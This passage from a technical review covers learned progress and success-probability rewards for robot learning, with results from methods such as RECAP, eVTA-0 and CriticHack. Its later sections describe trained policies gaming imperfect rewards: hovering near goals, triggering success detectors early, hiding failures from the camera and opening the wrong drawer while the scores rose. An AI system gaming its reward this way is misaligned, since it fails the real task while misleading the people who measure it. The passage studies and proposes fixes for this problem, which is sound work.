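When demonstrations were weighted by ReTVL's scores, policies succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 62.5% for the steps-remaining model and 41% for equal weights. The gain makes sense because ReTVL gave manually identified bad actions an average weight of 0.11, against 0.54 for the steps-remaining model. One weakness is that ReTVL assumes every correction works. If the robot drops the lid again on its second try, the labels still train the model to give a rising score.

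*Event2Reward* covers failed corrections too. Its annotations distinguish four events: a stall, a loss that the robot recovers from, a loss that it doesn't recover from, and a point after which a failed attempt gets no further. Each annotation identifies a reference moment and the interval to compare with it. For a cup that the robot drops and picks up again, the loss at a moment after the drop is

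$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; p - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\big)^2$$

where $p$ is the predicted progress at that moment, $p_a$ and $p_r$ are the predictions before the drop and after the recovery, and $m$ is a margin. If $p_a$ and $p_r$ are both 0.5 and the margin is 0.1, any prediction up to 0.4 has no loss, while 0.55 has a loss of 0.0225. The model must lower its score after the drop, but nobody has to decide whether the right value is 0.4 or 0.

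The researchers tested these relations on four long tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household manipulation. All the reward models started from the same checkpoint, trained on time labels. The table gives the policy's average success rate over the course of its training:

| Further training of the reward model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Time labels | 19.6% |
| Time labels and comparisons of whole executions | 19.4% |
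| Time labels and event relations | 36.7% |

The second and third models used the same additional recordings, so this is good evidence for labelling the points where progress changes, at least on these tasks. Time labels were still useful, because a model trained further on relations alone gave the frames of an execution scores that varied by only 0.002, too little to guide a policy. The combined model's scores varied by 0.51, although it satisfied only 54% of the relations on held-out executions with an unrecovered loss.

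On real robots, the full method raised the average success rate on three precise insertion tasks to 60.0% after 30 minutes of practice, compared with 37.8% for Robometer and 23.3% for a success-only reward. On three simpler manipulation tasks, the rates were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%, respectively. Each figure is an average over three training runs per task.

### Final outcomes

Success or failure is the simplest label to give an execution. *ViVa* combines it with the time remaining. For frame $t$ of an execution with $T$ frames, the label is

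$$G_t = \begin{cases}\dfrac{T-t}{T} & \text{if the attempt succeeds}\\[2mm] \dfrac{T-t}{T}+1 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

Lower labels are better. Labels run from 0 up to 1 for successful attempts and from 1 up to 2 for failed ones, so the two ranges never overlap.

Within a failed attempt, the label still improves with time. In the dropped run of the cup task, it goes from 1.5 just before the drop to 1.25 just after it. A model can nevertheless learn that the drop is bad, because the frames before it also occur in successes. For an image $x$, the average label is

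$$\mathbb{E}[G_t \mid x] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{T-t}{T}\,\middle|\,x\right] + \mathbb{P}(\text{failure}\mid x)$$

If 90% of attempts succeed and every failure is a drop, the average label before the drop is $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$. After the cup falls, the label worsens to $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. It then improves to 1 as the arm continues without the cup, because the remaining time is still part of the label.

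ViVa adapts a video generator to predict this value along with the robot's future joint positions. The researchers compared it with a value model based on a vision-language model, using 50 held-out executions for each of three tasks. They checked whether the score moved the right way after an error, which random scores would do about half the time. ViVa's score did so for all the errors in shirt folding, 61% in packing a box and 78% in tidying a paper roll, against 50%, 51% and 67% for the other model. Policies trained with ViVa succeeded 80% of the time on average, compared with 63.3% for the other model. These results reflect the change of network more than the effect of the labels.

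That pipeline came from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, call it RECAP. It gives a reward of −1 at every step before the end, then 0 for a success or a large penalty, $-C$, for a failure. The value of a moment is thus

$$V = -\mathbb{E}[\text{steps remaining}] - C\,\mathbb{P}(\text{failure})$$

$C$ determines how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a failure. If $C$ is 1,000, reducing the chance of failure by 10 percentage points is worth 100 extra steps.

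The value model learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and attempts in which a person took over to correct it. RECAP then estimates whether each recorded action led to a better result than the value model predicted. The policy learns from both good and bad actions, each with a text label marking it as positive or negative. When the robot performs a task, the policy receives the positive label as input.

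Amin and colleagues used RECAP to train robots to make espresso, assemble boxes and fold laundry. Compared with a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved failures. Human corrections contributed to some of these gains, but in a separate T-shirt folding test without corrections, two rounds of practice still increased successes per hour by about 50%.

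eVTA-0, from *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, removes the time term and predicts only the probability of success. Its training target for the last frame is the outcome. For every earlier frame, the target is the prediction that a slowly updated copy of the model makes one step later. Information about the outcome therefore spreads backwards through the execution. The researchers prove that, with unlimited data and exact fitting at each step, this procedure gives the true success probability.

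In practice, a failed attempt gets a final label above 0 if it resembles successful ones, as measured by a pretrained video model. This gives some credit to a robot that ran out of time just before finishing, but it could also give credit to an arm that makes the usual movements without the cup.

Trained on 1,600 attempts at LIBERO tasks, eVTA-0 ranked successes above failures almost perfectly, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.98. Robometer, fine-tuned on demonstrations and artificially perturbed failures from the same benchmark, scored 0.85. However, eVTA-0 had an advantage because the same policy produced its training attempts and the test attempts.

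Using eVTA-0 as the reward for a newer policy raised success rates by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points across the four groups of LIBERO tasks. On the long tasks, it raised success by 10.8 points, while Robometer's reward lowered it by 13.8 points. But in *Event2Reward*'s experiments on long LIBERO tasks, Robometer did better than a success-only reward (41% against 27%). The two teams used different learning algorithms, so neither result settles how useful Robometer's scores are.

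### Choosing between progress and success probability

A dropped cup within easy reach means no progress but can still mean a good chance of success. The table compares it with a cup that is above the shelf but slipping from the gripper, using plausible values for two policies:

| Situation | Progress | Success probability, policy that retries | Success probability, policy that never retries |
|---|---|---|---|
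| Cup on the table, within easy reach | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cup above the shelf, slipping | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A slipping cup scores higher on progress than a dropped one, but a policy that retries is more likely to succeed from the dropped cup. A reward based on success probability could therefore teach the robot to put down a badly held cup and grasp it again, while a progress reward would penalise putting it down. Similarly, Ghasemipour and colleagues' estimate of remaining steps fell when their robot dropped a badly angled peg.

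Success probability gives less guidance at the extremes. If a policy never succeeds, the probability is 0 in every frame, so the model can't distinguish a robot that grasps the cup from one that misses it. Progress labels can make that distinction, and they also suit a person monitoring a robot, who may want to know what it has done so far regardless of what it is likely to do next.

The last two columns also show why a model of success probability is hard to reuse. A model trained on a policy that never retries learns to predict failure when the cup is dropped. Once the policy learns to retry, that prediction is wrong, and the robot could lose reward in situations it can now handle. A progress label of 0 for a cup on the table, however, is correct for both policies.

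RECAP deals with this by refitting the value model after each round of practice. In the eVTA-0 experiments on real robots, updating the reward model as the policy improved raised success rates by 8 to 12 points over a fixed model, with the same amount of data and policy training. The advantage was 15 to 20 points in unfamiliar conditions. Some reuse is still possible, since in the LIBERO experiments eVTA-0 helped a different policy from the one that had produced its training data.

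### The cost of the labels

| Method | What someone has to mark | Recordings used |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | Start and end of every stage | 700 shirt-folding demonstrations |
| ReSTEP | Stages, and start and end of every error | 3,156 episodes of two tasks |
| ReTVL | Outcome, and the start of each correction | 30 per task |
| *Event2Reward* | Type and timing of each event | About 100,000 raw records, then 10 per new task |
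| RECAP | Success or failure | 600 per round in one shirt-folding test |

Stage labels take the most planning, because someone has to divide each new task into stages and find the boundaries in every video. Errors are rarer than stage boundaries, but annotators have to watch whole recordings to find them. ReTVL reduces this work by letting an operator mark a correction while collecting the data.

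*Event2Reward* needs about a minute of human annotation for the five imperfect executions it uses in each new real-robot task. That figure excludes the original dataset, for which people inspected the whole collection and annotated every execution they kept. GPT-5.6 Sol also annotated the executions, and it agreed with the human annotators about the main type of event in 88% of 8,146 RoboArena executions. A model could take over much of this work, but people would still have to resolve the disagreements.

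A person can label an outcome in seconds, and a simulator can do it automatically. Producing enough attempts takes more work. In RECAP's strictest shirt-folding test, which required the collar to face up, the robot reached a 97% success rate after two rounds of 600 attempts. If every attempt had lasted the full 200 seconds allowed, they would have taken 67 hours of robot time, and someone would have had to reset the shirt 1,200 times.

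## What a policy learns when it is optimised against such a reward

An error in a learned score harms a policy trained against it if the robot can learn some other behaviour that earns at least as much reward as doing the task. Whether such a behaviour exists depends on the score and on how an engineer turns the score into a reward.

### Adding up a difference reward

Without discounting, a difference reward over an attempt of $T$ steps adds up to the last score minus the first, $s_T-s_0$. If the score is just elapsed time, $t/T$, and all attempts last equally long, the total reward is always 1, whether the robot shelves the cup, drops it or never moves. This reward gives the policy no guidance, but it also offers nothing to exploit. The same is true with discounting, or when the score itself is the reward, because the robot's behaviour still doesn't affect the total.

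The length of an attempt matters if the robot can influence it. Suppose the score is the number of elapsed frames divided by a limit of 20, and the attempt ends once the cup is on the shelf. A robot that finishes in four frames earns 0.2, while one that delays until the limit earns 1.

When attempts have equal length, a policy can exploit only what it can change, such as the visible signs that a frame comes late in a demonstration, for example an open gripper on an arm near the shelf. If the score depends on the arm, a robot receives a 1 for completing the usual motion with or without the cup. Moving an arm to a shelf is easier to learn than grasping a cup, so the policy may well learn the motion without the cup.

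Difference rewards do prevent a policy from accumulating reward by going in loops. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which concerns AI agents that work with images, proves that a reward $F(a,b)$ for moving from score $a$ to score $b$ totals zero over every loop exactly when $F(a,b)=h(b)-h(a)$ for some function $h$. To see why the reward must have this form, let $h(x)$ be the reward for going from 0 to $x$. Going from 0 to $a$, on to $b$ and back to 0 must earn nothing in total, and so must going directly from 0 to $b$ and back. The step from $a$ to $b$ must therefore earn $h(b)-h(a)$.

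### Hovering beside the goal

If the robot receives the score itself as its reward at every step, finishing the cup task in four steps earns $0.25+0.5+0.75+1=2.5$. Hovering above the shelf, where the score is 0.75, for 20 steps earns 15.

The table compares a robot that finishes the task with one that hovers, under three rewards. The hovering robot reaches the shelf at step 3 and stays above it until the 22-step limit.

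| Reward at each step | Finish, attempt ends | Finish, attempt continues to step 22 | Hover until step 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.5 | 20.5 | 15.75 |
| Score minus 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −6.25 |
| Change in score | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Hovering near the goal earns more than finishing the task only when the reward is the score itself and finishing ends the attempt. *SCoCaT* (2026) proves a similar result for spacecraft docking with a hand-written reward. If no reward follows arrival at the goal, a policy that hovers nearby can earn more than one that docks.

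Discounting rarely removes the incentive to delay. With the cup above the shelf, placing it now gives a return of 1, while waiting one step and then placing it gives $0.75+\gamma$. Placing it immediately gives a higher return only if $\gamma$ is below 0.25, and typical values are above 0.9.

A success bonus helps if it is large enough, as ReWiND's was. Here it would have to exceed 13.25. Another solution is to subtract 1 from the reward at every step, as Robometer's published recipe for reinforcement learning does. That recipe ends the attempt when Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. The subtraction removes the incentive to hover, but it creates an incentive to trigger the success detector early, because each remaining step lowers the total reward.

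### What discounting changes

With a discount factor, plain differences no longer cancel exactly:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(s_{t+1}-s_t)=\gamma^{T-1}s_T-s_0+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}s_t$$

The last term adds a small reward for each step the robot spends at a high score. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this encourages a robot to stay in a high-progress state instead of finishing. In the cup task, the effect is too weak to cause this by itself. With $\gamma=0.99$, finishing in four steps earns about 0.99 and stopping above the shelf earns about 0.74.

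Stopping becomes attractive when the last step is risky, a case that Tan and colleagues also mention. Suppose the robot places the cup successfully with probability $p$ and otherwise drops it, which returns the score to 0. Ignoring discounting, trying changes its expected total by

$$0.25p-0.75(1-p)=p-0.75$$

A robot that would succeed 60% of the time earns more reward by holding the cup above the shelf until time runs out than by trying to place it, even if the score measures progress perfectly. The robot would need a success rate above 75% for trying to be the better choice. A success bonus of 1 lowers that threshold to 37.5%.

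Tan and colleagues use a potential-based reward with a success bonus:

$$r_t=\mathbf{1}\{\text{success}\}+\gamma s_{t+1}-s_t$$

At a constant score of 0.75, the robot now loses 0.0075 per step. If the attempt never ended, the discounted losses would add up to 0.75, the same as the loss from dropping the cup, so the robot would gain nothing by holding still instead of trying. In an attempt of $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T s_T$ remains, which still favours ending at a high score unless the engineer sets the final potential to zero.

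Without this shaping, the average success rate on three real-robot tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robot learned to reach "good-enough" states and stay there. This is a clear case of stalling under a video-learned reward, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of discounting, because the full reward differs from a plain difference in both the discount factor and the bonus.

The bonus also depends on the learned score, since the system counts a task as complete when estimated progress reaches 0.95. An unfinished task that reaches this threshold still earns the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem guarantees only that the shaping preserves the best policy for that bonus. Tan and colleagues partly guard against false completions by comparing an estimate of progress measured from the start with one measured back from the goal. When the two disagree, as they tend to in unfamiliar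 situations, the system gives less weight to the new estimate.

### Hovering and false success in experiments

*SOLE-R1* is a demanding test because its robots started with random movements and had no demonstrations or true rewards. It compared the highest progress each reward model predicted with what the robots achieved. When GPT-5 or Gemini models supplied the reward, policies mostly failed by reaching situations that the models scored highly even though the task was not done. For example, a policy could hide an object from the camera in a way that the model scored as lifting it.

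An ablation of SOLE-R1 kept the reversed excerpts of successful videos in the training data but removed the failures created by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations. Exploitation increased substantially. Robots raised their predicted progress by hovering near the target object, lining up with it or hiding the failure from view. Reversed footage taught the model that scores can fall, but did not prepare it for a gripper that is close to an object but not holding it.

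SOLE-R1 uses its progress score as the reward at every step. It also tested potential-based shaping but found the simpler reward sufficient. Robots trained with the simpler reward reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, so rewarding the score itself does not always lead to hovering. Finishing the task would still earn the most reward in attempts that continue after completion.

*Dejavu* (2025) describes a similar risk for a reward based on how closely the robot's view matches a frame from an earlier execution. A robot could find a matching pose and keep "vibrating in place". Without the penalties for idling, the policy succeeded about as often on LIBERO tasks but took noticeably longer.

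### A policy that opens the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (October 2026) is the most thorough study of what such rewards teach a policy. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The study fine-tuned a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise, over 40 rounds of 126 attempts.

The robot received one reward at the end of each attempt, Robometer's estimated probability of success. The researchers measured the true outcome from the simulator. They counted a wrong-drawer failure when the robot didn't open the middle drawer far enough and opened the upper one by more than another 20 millimetres.

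Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, on 512 fixed test scenarios. Each reward had three or five training runs.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
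| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The true-completion reward raised only the success rate, since the 1.6-point change in wrong-drawer failures is within the margin of error. In all five Robometer runs, wrong-drawer failures rose by at least 9 points. Judged by success rate alone, training would have appeared to be working.

The researchers also trained a second starting policy and compared its behaviour in each test scenario before and after training. Across five runs, 302 failures that did not involve the wrong drawer became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures. Training had mostly replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that opened a drawer, often the wrong one.

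The rule for ending attempts in Robometer's recipe was also flawed. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the success detector fired on 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of successes. On average it fired at step 236 of 300 for the wrong drawer and step 295 for the right one, so opening the wrong drawer also reduced the total per-step penalty.

The effect carried over to a physical Franka arm, which ran the simulation-trained policies without further training for 120 trials per condition. Robometer training raised success from 10.8% to 17.5% and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. Training with true completion as the reward gave 20.0% success and 10.0% wrong-drawer failures.

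### How overall accuracy hid the fault

Before training, Robometer's AUROC on this policy's attempts was 0.850, which means that a random success scored higher than a random failure 85% of the time. When successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than chance.

The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 were of other kinds, which Robometer separated from successes with an AUROC of 0.914:

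$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914\approx 0.850$$

Most failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved little, and these dominated the average.

The researchers then rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every group of attempts averaged below 0.02, so Robometer's scores did depend on the type of task in the instruction. But Robometer did not match the instruction to the right drawer. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average than those that opened the top one.

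### Predicting which failures will grow

*CriticHack* explains the result with a standard formula for optimisation with a penalty on change. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, $\pi_0$. The best policy then reweights each possible execution $\tau$ according to its reward $r(\tau)$:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

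A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. When optimisation is weak, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts.

On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. Both should therefore become more common. As a rough illustration, if every attempt received the average score for its type and $\beta=1$, the formula would raise successes from 17% to 23% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 18%. Other failures, which average about 0.18, would fall from 69% to 58%.

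A second task tested whether the rule could predict the result in advance. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube of a similar red stood nearby. The starting policy usually chose a cube by its position, so it could stack the wrong cube instead of the correct one. The relevant comparison was therefore between correct and wrong stacks, rather than across all attempts.

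Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there. When the wrong cube was in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in this arrangement, and it raised them from 20% to 69% of attempts. They predicted no increase in two other arrangements, where wrong stacks disappeared.

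Choosing the right comparison takes some knowledge of the policy. Wrong stacks averaged 0.52 when the correct cube was in the favoured position. That was below the 0.73 for correct stacks but above the overall average of 0.34, so the rule used for the drawer would have wrongly predicted an increase.

The rule was right in all nine main studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. Applying the rule requires labelling 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, whereas a single training run uses 5,040 attempts. In videos of the starting policy on the physical robot, wrong-drawer failures scored 0.59 on average, successes 0.34 and all attempts 0.10, so the rule would have given a warning there too.

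### Removing the reward for the wrong object

The researchers' fix removes the score a robot earns by moving objects the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated attempt, the program puts those objects back where they started, renders the eight frames again and gives them to the same reward model. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer as it was at the start.

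This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while that of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, close to the results with true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, training on the repaired reward eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. Policies trained this way also did better on the physical robot, where they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

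Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. On the drawer task, successful attempts usually nudged another drawer, and training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair requires a simulator that can reset individual objects. It also wouldn't correct errors about the named object, such as rewarding the robot for a cup it has dropped.

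These experiments show that a reward model can favour behaviour that looks like progress on the task, but they do not directly measure whether it tracks time. Every drawer attempt was scored over the same 300 steps, so a score based only on elapsed time could not have favoured the wrong drawer. The arm's motion can't be the whole explanation either, because the scores fell even though the repair left the arm unchanged in the images. Robometer was responding to an open drawer, regardless of which one it was.

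### More optimisation requires a more accurate reward

The same formula explains why errors become more serious as optimisation gets stronger. At first, any outcome that scores above average becomes more common. Later, only the highest-scoring outcomes keep becoming more common, and if those are failures, they begin to replace successes.

*CriticHack* observed both stages. In a separate drawer experiment, the policy's network stayed fixed and training only adjusted the choice among 24 starting noise sequences. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. Gentler optimisation delays the problem but doesn't remove it. During fine-tuning of the second starting policy's whole network, wrong-drawer failures were already slightly more common after 10 rounds and kept increasing.

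Liang and colleagues conclude in their survey that a reward model must be more accurate the harder a policy is optimised against it, because training can push the policy towards cases where motion, time or appearance no longer match the task state. RoboReward-4B was accurate enough to select good recordings in RRM-Bench-1K, yet training against the larger RoboReward-8B made wrong-drawer failures much more common.

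Imperfect rewards can still improve policies considerably. In the Robometer experiments, Liang and colleagues improved an existing robot policy by learning which noise to feed it. After at most 45 minutes of practice, its success rate on a one-stage task rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer as the reward and to 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

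On a two-stage task, the reward model also determined when the robot moved to the second stage. The success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. False successes do more harm here because they can send the robot to the second stage before it has completed the first.

Tan and colleagues' method averaged 95.2% success on eight real-world tasks, compared with 68.0% for a success-only reward. In simulation, the success rates were similar, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but training with the learned reward took about 30% less practice. TimeRewarder reached nearly perfect success on most of its simulated tasks when a true success signal accompanied its time-based score.

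Overall success rates like these can't rule out the fault that *CriticHack* found, because success rose there too. To detect it, someone has to classify the failures before and after training, using the simulator's state or a person's judgment instead of the learned score.
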